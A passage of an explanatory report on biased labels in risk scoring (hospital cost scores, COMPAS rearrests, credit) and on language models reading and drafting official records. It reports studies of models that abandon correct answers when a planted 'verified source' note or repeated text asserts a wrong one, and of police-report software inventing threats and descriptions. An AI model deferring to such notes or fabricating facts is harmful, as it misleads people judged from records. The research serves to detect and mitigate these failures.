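Whether a medical debt matters also depends on which credit score a lender uses. VantageScore dropped all medical collections from its current models in 2023, while older FICO scores that are still widely used count some of them. In July 2025 the federal housing regulator said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, would accept VantageScore 4.0. The New York Fed switched from an Equifax score to VantageScore 4.0 for its household debt reports in May 2026. Anyone who follows borrowers across that date could mistake the effect of the new formula for a change in behaviour unless they allow for the switch.

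Newer scores can also use rent payments when a file includes them. If Blattner and Nelson are right, this should help people with thin files more than a better algorithm would. But the benefit depends on what landlords report, and they are free to report only the tenants who fall behind.

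## Hospital spending and rearrest as labels

An accurate label can still measure the wrong thing. A hospital knows what it spent on a patient but may not know how ill she is. A court can find out whether police arrested a defendant again but not whether he committed another crime. Developers can choose another label, leave out some inputs or correct the label statistically.

### A score for patients who need extra care

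Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes for patients with complex illnesses. The dedicated nurses and extra appointments are expensive, so software helps to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

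The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, using the previous year's insurance claims and no information about race. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, and insurers already have the bills, so cost seems a sensible stand-in for need. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, even though the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

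This happened because hospitals spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Spending therefore partly measured how easily patients could get ordinary care.

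To see how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data. Of the patients in the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, and 26.7% were when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second figure is well below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because a model has to predict illness, while the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have.

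The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Changing the label produced a large improvement, but the test relies on a count of chronic conditions taken from diagnosis codes, which a doctor enters only after seeing the patient. Ceccon and colleagues list underdiagnosis, caused by poor care and barriers to access, among the common sources of label bias in medicine. A model trained on diagnoses will underestimate illness in a group that doctors underdiagnose, as with untested patients in sepsis models, and a test against diagnoses will not reveal the error.

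Test results offer a partial check because they measure the body directly. In the hospital's data, Black patients had higher average blood sugar and blood pressure, which supports the finding that they were sicker. But the hospital has blood test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests. If Black patients are underdiagnosed, the original gap was wider than the diagnoses show, and the new label only partly corrects the scores.

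Developers sometimes have to choose between several possible labels with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for comparing labels on small samples, using 1,024 patients to choose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. Such a method can find the least biased of the available labels, but it can't fill in diagnoses that doctors never made.

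### Diagnoses that bring in money

Diagnosis codes can also overstate illness. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older and disabled people, pays private insurers more for members with more serious recorded conditions, so an insurer can profit by sending a nurse to a member's home to look for diagnoses or by searching old charts for them.

In October 2024 the health department's inspector general estimated that insurers had received $7.5 billion for 2023 based on diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments and related chart reviews. For 1.7 million members, the records showed no follow-up visit, test, procedure or supplies for those conditions. Some of the diagnoses may have been false and others may have been real illnesses that nobody treated, but the payment records alone cannot show which were which.

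A model that uses these codes to measure need would favour members whose insurers search hardest for diagnoses. Underdiagnosis and overcoding affect different people, so they do not simply cancel out. A man with an untreated illness may have an empty file because he never sees a doctor, while a woman with a thorough insurer may have a long list of minor conditions.

Predicting costs more accurately would not help either. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which one imagines a model that predicts its label perfectly and considers what worries remain. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) offers a partial real-world version. Its model predicts costs much better than Medicare's current formula, which relies on diagnoses. It places 15.8% of Black beneficiaries in the tenth of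 people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% under the current formula. The new figure is very close to the 16.0% who were in the lowest tenth by actual cost. But if some of them spent little because they could not get care, a payment system based on the new model would give insurers less money to look after them.

### Why courts use rearrest

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and sometimes in sentencing and parole. One of the best-known systems, COMPAS, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10. A judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, especially a violent one. Official records don't include undetected crimes, so developers train and test these scores on new arrests or charges.

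Developers of tools that predict reoffending could count only violent offences, but rearrests for violence are fairly rare, which leaves few cases to train on. They could count only convictions, but those also depend on prosecutors and the available evidence. The COMPAS manual defines recidivism as any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Someone who is likely to be caught with drugs can therefore get a high score without being dangerous.

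In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated Black people higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. As with the error rates in Amsterdam, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness when the groups' recorded rearrest rates differ. Both sides also treated rearrest as a true record of crime, so neither could show whether the score predicted crime fairly.

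### When an extra input makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can make it worse when the label is biased. Developers usually assume that more information can only help, since a model can ignore a useless input.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, and in each of them the same 200 people commit a crime every year. Police catch half of the offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a tenth in the other, and arrest nobody by mistake. After one year, these are the residents who have no arrest on record:

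| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest | 900 | 980 |
| Will commit a crime next year | 100 (11%) | 180 (18%) |
| Police will arrest next year | 50 (5.6%) | 18 (1.8%) |

In the heavily policed neighbourhood, a clean record is stronger evidence that a person has not offended, because an offender there would probably have been caught. Residents with clean records are therefore less likely to offend than their counterparts elsewhere, but three times as likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give them higher risk scores when it should give them lower ones.

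The usual test rewards this mistake. The figures below show ranking accuracy for all 2,000 residents, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Inputs | Tested against next year's arrests | Tested against next year's crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrest only | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Past arrest and neighbourhood | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The general result follows from a short calculation. Let Y be the truth, and let a be the prediction from the existing inputs. When the developer adds another input, the prediction changes by some amount d, which averages zero among people with the same existing inputs. The average squared error against the truth then changes by

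mean of (a + d − Y)² − mean of (a − Y)² = mean of d² − 2 × mean of dY.

The first term on the right is always positive if the new input changes any predictions. The second depends on whether the input raises the scores of people who really offend. If it lowers their scores on balance, or has no relation to offending given the other inputs, the error must increase. Even if it raises their scores on balance, the error still increases when the mean of dY is less than half the mean of d².

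The researchers give a simpler rule for models in which the new input has a straight-line effect. The developer should leave the new input out if, among people who are alike on the existing inputs, it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one. The rule does not apply when the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, because extra inputs generally help in that case.

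A developer can measure how an input relates to arrests, but not how it relates to undetected crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and a second on the same inputs plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They then simulated future crimes under different assumptions about how likely people arrested in heavily policed areas were to offend, compared with others of the same age and record. The smaller model was better if people arrested in those areas were less likely to offend, and the larger one was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. A developer could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

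The hospital data allowed a fuller test, because they contained a measure of health as well as costs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending, using artificial data that Obermeyer's team had released in place of real records to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 inputs, while the other used 128 measures of current health and left out past spending, race, sex and age. The smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

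A developer who must use a biased label can sometimes reduce the harm by choosing the inputs carefully. In this test, though, the measure of success again came from recorded diagnoses. Leaving out past spending would not help a sick patient whose illness was also missing from the health inputs.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that the apparent harm from fairness rules depends on a biased label, arrests. A rule that makes a model worse at predicting arrests might make it no worse, or even better, at predicting crimes. They are replying to critics who argue that fairness rules make courts release more dangerous people.

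They trained a standard model on the COMPAS data, then adjusted it so that it rated Black and other defendants high risk at similar rates. Measured against the outcome it had learned to predict, the model became 31% less accurate for Black defendants and 4.5% less accurate for everyone else. They argue that this loss should not worry courts much, because police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct.

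The argument is sound in principle. Suppose a court has 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and 40 in each group will commit another crime. Police will catch 30 of the Black offenders and 15 of the white ones. For simplicity, suppose that every model below rates only real offenders as high risk:

| Model | Black defendants rated high risk | White defendants rated high risk | Offenders rated low risk |
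|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts arrests perfectly | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| Equal, by raising white defendants' scores | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Equal, by lowering Black defendants' scores | 15 | 15 | 50 |

The second model is better than the first at identifying people who will commit crimes, but it scores worse when tested against arrests, because police will never catch 15 of the white defendants it rates high risk. Here, making the model fairer does not make it less accurate, although the court may have to detain more people.

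The third model treats the groups just as equally, but it rates 15 more offenders as low risk than the first model does. This is the best reply to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. If arrests are biased because white offenders escape arrest, the Black people whom police arrested may still have committed crimes. A court that knows the gap in arrests is unfair still doesn't know whether to raise one group's scores or lower the other's.

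Their results look more like the third model. They compared the adjusted model's predictions with follow-up data on new offences, which still came from official records. Across all defendants, the number wrongly rated high risk fell from 90 to 3, while the number rated low risk who had a new recorded offence rose from 231 to 421. (The article defines "false positive" in two opposite ways, and these figures use the one that fits its discussion.) The adjusted model seems to have reached equality mainly by rating very few people high risk. That would be harmless if the 190 additional cases were wrongful arrests or trivial offences, but not if many were robberies.

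The article acknowledges that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little. It argues that the rule does not reduce safety if the correction is no larger than the bias in arrests, but the size of that bias is uncertain and varies by crime. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) studied police reports of violent crime from 16 states and found that the racial gap in the chance of arrest changed in size and direction with the details of the crime. A correction based on drug arrests could therefore make predictions of violence worse.

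The article also finds that ordinary models amplify the bias in their data. The ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable ratings, where 1 would mean equality, was 0.48 in the original data and 0.38 in the model's predictions. Part of this amplification may come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no ratings. If 55% of one group and 45% of another have a positive label, and group membership is the model's only input, a cutoff of 50% will flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Courts could avoid this distortion by using the probabilities instead.

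### Correcting labels with statistics

If a developer knows how often a record is wrong, the correction is simple. Let p be the true share of offenders in a group, m the chance that the record misses an offender, and f the chance that it wrongly lists someone else. The recorded share is then r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, so

p = (r − f)/(1 − m − f).

In the first of the two neighbourhoods above, police arrest 10% of residents and miss 50% of offenders, while in the second they arrest 2% and miss 90%. f is zero. Dividing each arrest rate by the share of offenders caught (10% by 0.5 and 2% by 0.1) gives the correct offending rate of 20% in both places.

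The correction also works for individual scores if m and f are the same for everyone in the group. If they are the same for the whole population, the correction changes the scores but not their order. Guerdan and colleagues warn that errors often depend on a person's characteristics, in which case a single pair of error rates is not enough.

Developers who don't know the error rates can try a range of them. If a survey suggests that police catch between 5% and 20% of offenders in the lightly policed neighbourhood, the true share of offenders there is between 10% and 40%. This range is too wide to show which neighbourhood has more crime, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 2%. Developers can also use a related approach, called sensitivity analysis, to work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion.

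All of these methods need information that the label itself does not contain:

| Method | What it does | Outside information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known error rates | Works back from the recorded share to the true one | How often the record misses true cases and adds false ones, for each relevant group |
| Bounds or sensitivity analysis | Repeats the calculation for many possible error rates | Believable limits on those rates |
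| Comparing several records | Infers the error rates from how often the records disagree | Reason to think that their errors are unrelated |
| Expert agreement | Replaces the label with the experts' decision in cases where they agree | Reason to think that experts who agree are right |
| Causal model of past decisions | Estimates what would have happened under a different decision | The reasons for past decisions, or decisions made by lot |

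Comparing several records of the same fact can miss an error when the records depend on the same event. Administrative files often contain more than one sign of a fact, and biostatisticians use such comparisons to judge diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. But a diagnosis and a prescription usually come from the same visit to a doctor, and a conviction usually follows an arrest. If a patient never sees a doctor, both medical records will be wrong, and because they agree, the error will look correct. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, since doctors or judges may share a prejudice.

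The last method deals with decisions that change the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues draw a diagram linking the inputs, the facts that only the human decision-maker saw, the decision, the true outcome and the recorded one. At the hospital, enrolling a patient in the programme can raise her costs while improving her health. Suppose she would have a 40% chance of a health crisis without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A model trained on similar patients who were enrolled would predict the 20% risk, and might recommend withdrawing the nurse whose care lowers her risk.

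The diagram shows which facts are missing but does not supply them. To estimate the 40%, an analyst needs comparable patients who did not enrol, and a record of everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' health. If doctors enrolled people partly because they looked frail, and nobody recorded that, the comparison will be wrong. For defendants, the missing cases are people whom judges detained, because people in jail have little chance of being rearrested.

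Researchers have often avoided these problems by assuming that the label is correct. Guerdan and colleagues looked at 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictions. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the label matched the real outcome, that the person and the model had the same information, and that the decision did not affect the outcome. The results of those experiments may not carry over to a courtroom or a hospital. A judge who ignores a score, for example, might know something that the model does not.

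Hospitals can obtain some of the missing information more easily than courts can. A hospital could invite a random sample of patients, including people who rarely see a doctor, for an examination and compare the results with their diagnosis codes. Some people would decline, so the hospital would have to check whether those who came differed from those who stayed away. If a care programme has more eligible patients than places, the hospital could fill some places by lottery. It would then learn which patients benefit from the programme, which it cannot learn from their costs or diagnoses.

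## Language models that read and write official documents

The models described so far receive a record as a row of coded details. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read the whole file, including the letters and notes that explain why a clerk chose a code. That could allow a reading closer to what Garfinkel called contractual, but it helps only if the model distinguishes what someone wrote from what happened. People have also begun using language models to write official records, most visibly police reports.

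### When two sources disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 openly available models choose between conflicting sources. For each of a set of fictional people, buildings and events, they made two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. This gave them 7,440 pairs of equally plausible claims, with no right answer for the models to know.

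The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each answer when neither table had a source. They then named a source for each table and measured the change. If a model gives an answer a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when that answer comes from a government agency and the other answer comes from a social media user, the agency has an advantage of 10 percentage points.

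Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. In a dispute between a government benefits office and an individual claimant, these models would probably favour the office even if neither side had any evidence.

Most of these questions could not be answered from the tables, and the best response was to say so. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as an option, seven of the models gave it a probability below 4%, even when the sources were named.

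Repetition could overturn the ranking. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. Naming two different users above a single table shifted the answers by only 6 points. An instruction to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider the sources removed almost 80% of the effect.

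Official files contain many copies of the same account. An arresting officer's account may reappear in the charge sheet, the prosecutor's summary and the bail report. A lawyer will recognise that all four documents give one person's account, but a language model may treat the copies as extra evidence. Both the repetition and the government's name would then make the model more likely to accept the account.

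### Notes from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, used trivia questions that have right answers. They gave each question to a model once alone and once with a note claiming that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. They counted how many of the model's correct answers changed to that wrong answer. In a separate comparison, they attributed the same wrong answer either to the verified source or to a user who claimed to be an expert.

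| Model | Correct answers lost after the source's note | Rise in wrong answers, verified source | Rise in wrong answers, expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 points | 20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 points | 15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

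Three other models lost between 45% and 83% of their correct answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the only one of the eight that the note barely affected. The researchers could not score about 23% of its replies, but that share was the same with and without the note, so the unscored replies probably don't include many changed answers. Gemini's result shows that a model can resist such a note, but not how Google achieved this.

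GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 hardly responded to the supposed expert but often followed the source. Developers have worked hard to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user claims. Kumar and Chopra asked whether models follow a source because of the same internal fault.

While a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over many prompts with the source's note and subtracted the average for the same questions without it. The difference is a "direction", a pattern of change that the note tends to produce. They calculated another direction for the user's claim. They could then remove either one while the model was answering, using the formula

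h′ = h − (h · v)v.

Here h is the list of numbers, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h · v measures how much of the direction is present in h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h · v is 3 and h′ is (0, 4), which is h without the part along v.

If following a source and agreeing with a user were one fault, removing either direction should reduce both equally. These are the changes in how often three models gave the wrong answer, in percentage points:

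| Model | Direction removed | When the source endorsed it | When the user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The two faults are therefore partly separate. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did, but the reverse was not true. The results for two other models were unclear. In OLMo-2, removing a direction linked to the model's general manner as an assistant worked about as well as removing the source direction, but a similar intervention had little effect in Gemma-4.

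A developer who has stopped a model from flattering its users should still test whether it accepts claims in documents too readily. Removing the direction also worked when the researchers put the false note in a block of retrieved text, which is closer to how a model would receive a case file. But it is not a ready-made fix, because they did not check whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source.

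### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

A model may know that a source is poor and still repeat it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, wrote a test of media literacy using artificial documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction. The instructions told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The models are now more than a year old, but the pattern of their mistakes is informative:

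| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an unreliable document has the answer, so the model should decline | 99–100% wrong | 99–100% wrong | 37–71% wrong |
| A reliable and an unreliable document disagree | 10–34% wrong | 1–28% wrong | 3–29% wrong |
| Write a summary without using the unreliable document | 20–79% wrong | 41–87% wrong | 5–67% wrong |

When asked directly, the models could identify the better sources. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, but then included in its summary a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

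The models did best when they also had a reliable document that contradicted the unreliable one. A model reading a benefit or police file seldom has such a document, and the file is often its only account of the person. This is more like the first task, where even the best model failed more than a third of the time.

### Why trivia is not a case file

These experiments show how easily models adopt a claim, but trusting an official source is usually sensible. Qwen3.5 got about 25% of Kumar and Chopra's trivia questions wrong without a note, while a model that always followed verified sources would get only 5% wrong if those sources were right 95% of the time. The experiment counted answers lost to false notes, so it could show the harm of trusting a source but not the benefit. Schuster and colleagues also required models to choose immediately, without the step-by-step reasoning that helped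 models on the media literacy test.

A study of medical questions by Emil Joswin and colleagues comes a little closer to professional work. According to Kumar and Chopra's summary, accuracy fell further when the misleading advice seemed to come from someone with more professional authority. But the study still tests whether a model will accept a wrong answer to the question it was asked. An entry in a case file can accurately record what an office did and still not answer a question about the person.

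Developers' published rules cover only part of this problem. Under both Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should treat instructions it finds in a document as information, not orders. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider how reliable the material is, and to be more sceptical of a poor website than of a well-established programming tool. Kumar and Chopra point out that a model could refuse a document's orders and still believe its false account of the facts. A source's reliability can also depend on the question. A benefit office is an excellent source on whether it stopped someone's payments but a weaker one on whether she lied.

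### Two answers about a fraud code

Suppose a benefit office writes to a claimant on 3 March, asking for her bank statements. She doesn't reply, so on 7 April the office ends her claim and enters the code "fraud". The code appears in the claim summary, the closing letter and a debt notice. A housing officer gives the file to a language model and asks whether the woman committed fraud.

The model might answer, "Yes. The benefit office found that she had committed fraud and ended her claim on 7 April." The office actually applied a rule about people who don't reply, without making any finding, so the answer is wrong about this even though it sounds like a faithful summary.

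A better answer would be, "The file does not establish that. The office used the fraud code after she failed to answer its letter of 3 March. There is no evidence in the file that she gave false information or received the letter. Her bank statements would help settle the question."

The difference can be large. Suppose the office has used the code 1,000 times, 300 of them after an investigation and 700 after no reply. Of the 300 people it investigated, 270 had cheated, and of the 700 who didn't reply, 210 had. Someone who sees only the code should put the chance of fraud at 48%, but someone who also sees that the claimant never replied should put it at 30%. Finding the code in three documents does not change the 30%, because all three come from the same decision.

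If the file contained a court judgment in which she admitted hiding a job, the model should instead answer yes and cite the judgment. If a model cast doubt on every entry, even a bank transfer in the office's own accounts, its users would soon stop reading the warnings. The model has to work out what kind of event produces a given entry, and the tests above don't measure that.

### How software drafts a police report

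Police officers have traditionally written reports from memory and notes. Axon, a large American supplier of body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that drafts reports from the cameras' recordings. Fradella and White (2026) report in *AI is writing police reports* that hundreds of American police departments use it.

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Axon researchers, describes how the company's program drafts a police report. The officer uploads the video and enters the type of incident and the severity of any charge. The program does not use these details in the draft, to avoid slanting the story towards the charge. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, leaving marked gaps where it lacks information. The officer has to edit every gap and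 sign the report before submitting it.

The draft depends on what people said within range of the microphone. If a man silently puts a knife on a table, the draft will omit the knife unless someone mentions it or the officer adds it. The transcript may also attribute one person's words to another. Some other products rely on facts that the officer types in or gives in a spoken interview, and some analyse the video too, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains.

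### Speed and quality

A trial by Ian Adams and colleagues, which covered 85 officers and 755 reports, found that AI did not make report writing faster. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites the trial under the title *No Man's Hand*. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Axon's Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. Their deputy chief said that checking the drafts used up time that the program saved, according to the digital rights group EFF. There is weaker evidence that Draft One does save time. Users told Axon that it saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time.

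Axon also asked 24 experts to compare 113 pairs of reports, one written with the program and one without. The experts did not know which was which. On a five-point scale, reports written with the program scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity did not differ significantly. Accuracy was not among the five criteria, so the study can't show whether the reports matched the recordings. If a report reads better but is no more accurate, its mistakes could be harder to notice.

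### Mistakes in the drafts

The most famous mistake happened in Heber City, Utah, where an AI tool wrote in a draft police report that an officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) repeats a sergeant's explanation to a local television station that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The mistake was harmless because no supervisor would approve that report.

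A more worrying one came to light when Australian police tested Draft One on an old case. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman said there were no threats. Fradella and White, who describe the case, note that nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, so a police report is often the main account used to settle a case. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty might never learn that the software had reversed a witness's words.

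British police have had similar problems. In a trial by Hertfordshire Constabulary, a program wrote in a witness statement that a woman was of average height and had brown hair, though nobody had described her in the interview. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) reports this case and another from the West Midlands, where Microsoft's Copilot supplied false information about a football match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv. That information went into the intelligence behind a decision to ban Maccabi fans from a different match. The chief constable had thought the information came from a Google search.

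Officers can correct only the errors they notice. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that an officer will not remember a whole conversation, and that comparing the transcript with the recording takes a long time. Even a low error rate per statement can therefore leave errors in signed reports. If each draft makes 40 factual statements, and each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of drafts will contain at least one error. If officers catch four errors in five, about 8% of the signed reports will still contain at least one.

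Those numbers are invented, and we can't estimate the real ones from the known cases, because those came to light through tests, complaints and luck. A fair study would check both software-drafted and officer-written reports against the recordings. Officers' reports also contain mistakes, and sometimes lies, so the software could be more accurate overall.

### California's disclosure law

California's governor signed SB 524, a law on AI-written police reports, on 10 October 2025. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require disclosure, although EFF had already named Utah among the states passing laws on these tools.

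A report written with AI must name each program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." This disclosure can appear on every page or in the body of the text, according to a California Legislature analysis. The officer must sign the report to confirm that the facts are true. The department must record who used the software and keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The draft does not count as the officer's own statement, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

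Keeping the draft is the most useful of these rules. An EFF investigation of Draft One in 2025 had found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report came from the software. Suppose a witness says on the recording that there were no threats:

| First draft | Signed report | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats | The software made a mistake and the officer missed it |
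| Threats | No threats | The officer corrected a mistake |
| No threats | Threats | The officer changed an accurate draft |

The sentence about AI would be the same in all three cases, so without the first draft nobody could tell the first from the third. The difference matters a great deal if the officer has to testify. The law gives defence lawyers and auditors the means to make this comparison, but they need both the draft and the recording, and time to go through them.

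Old drafts also created work in the Hertfordshire trial, because police had to disclose every version of a statement. Calder and colleagues warn that a defence lawyer could use a detail the software invented to suggest that a witness had changed her story, even if an officer had deleted that detail before she signed. Clearly labelling the draft as software-written would make that harder.

### Drafts as training data

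A signed report normally enters police files under the officer's name. If a developer later trains a model on those files, the software's wording and mistakes will look like an officer's observations. The California law, *SB 524 Law enforcement agencies*, limits this by barring vendors, with some exceptions, from sharing, selling or otherwise using the information that police give them to process. Because that restriction applies to vendors, a police department that trained its own model on its reports would still need to separate the text the software drafted from the rest.

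Suppose officers writing on their own describe a suspect as "agitated" in 10% of reports, but a drafting program uses the word twice as often as the reports it learned from. If officers use the program for half their reports and leave the word in, "agitated" will appear in 15% of the next year's reports. A program trained on those will use it in 30% of its drafts, raising the share of all reports that contain it to 20%, although suspects are no more agitated than before. There is no public evidence that this has happened with police reports.

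The company that sells the software may also have an interest in how reports are worded. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a company could train its software to leave out the use of its own products or to make them look good. Axon makes both the Taser stun gun and Draft One, so its software may draft the official account of an incident in which its weapon injured someone. Stanley does not report a case in which a company has trained its software this way.

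Drafting software could also make other errors harder to find. The misclassified assaults in Los Angeles were discovered because officers' narratives contradicted the codes. Axon now also sells Form One, which fills in forms. Officers in the Lafayette department complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*. If software fills in the form and writes the narrative from the same faulty transcript, the two will match, and an auditor who compares them will find nothing wrong. Calder and colleagues raise a related concern that officers' statements could become almost identical after passing through the same model. A language model that later read the file would then read the same account several times, and this kind of repetition changed the models' answers in the experiments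 by Schuster and colleagues.

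## Teaching a language model to separate a record from a fact

A few researchers have used the technology behind chatbots to train models on government register entries about people's lives instead of ordinary text. Others have looked for ways to make language models give less weight to unreliable sources, or to detect what information a model contains by examining its internal workings. This research gives some idea of which approaches could work on administrative records, though most of it was not about them.

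### Lives as sequences of entries

In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) built a model called life2vec from labour and health records in Danish national registers, which cover about six million people. The records run from 2008 to 2015. Each database entry becomes an event in a person's sequence, written in an artificial vocabulary. A salary entry, for example, turns into a few "words" for the income level, job, industry and city. Each event also includes the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008.

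In the first stage of training, the software hides some of the words and the model predicts them from the rest of the sequence. The model also learns to recognise whether a sequence is in the right order. Nobody gives it definitions, but it learns a good deal about what the words mean. For example, it placed the 100 income levels in order from lowest to highest, and put stomach cancer close to lung cancer. In the second stage, the researchers train it to predict a particular outcome.

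Researchers used life2vec to predict whether people aged 30 to 55 would survive the four years after 1 January 2016. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the other methods they tried. They also used it to predict answers to a personality questionnaire, such as whether people prefer jobs with a lot of social contact.

Death is an unusually good label because registers seldom contain errors about it. The main difficulty for Savcisens and colleagues was people who had emigrated or gone missing, so they used a training method that allows for some unrecorded deaths among people with no death on file. HMRC, by contrast, recorded Child Benefit claimants who didn't reply as having left the country.

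The hidden words have no such safeguard. Suppose 100 patients with similar sequences all have heart failure, but hospitals coded 30 of them as having asthma. When the software hides the diagnosis, the model does best if it gives asthma a probability of 30%. A model that correctly answered "heart failure" every time would get a worse training score. An illness that never brought anyone to a doctor leaves no word to hide, so the model gets no practice at predicting it. The training cannot teach the model to tell an event from its entry, because the sequences contain only entries. Life2vec predicted death better for people with more health entries, perhaps for related reasons.

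### What the Dutch registers left out

A register can be accurate and still lack the most useful fact. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. Births are easy to define and the registers record them well, so the label was close to the truth. Some teams used a survey of 1,382 people, and others used registers covering about six million.

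| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share of new parents the best model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| F1 score, which combines the two shares | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 score | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

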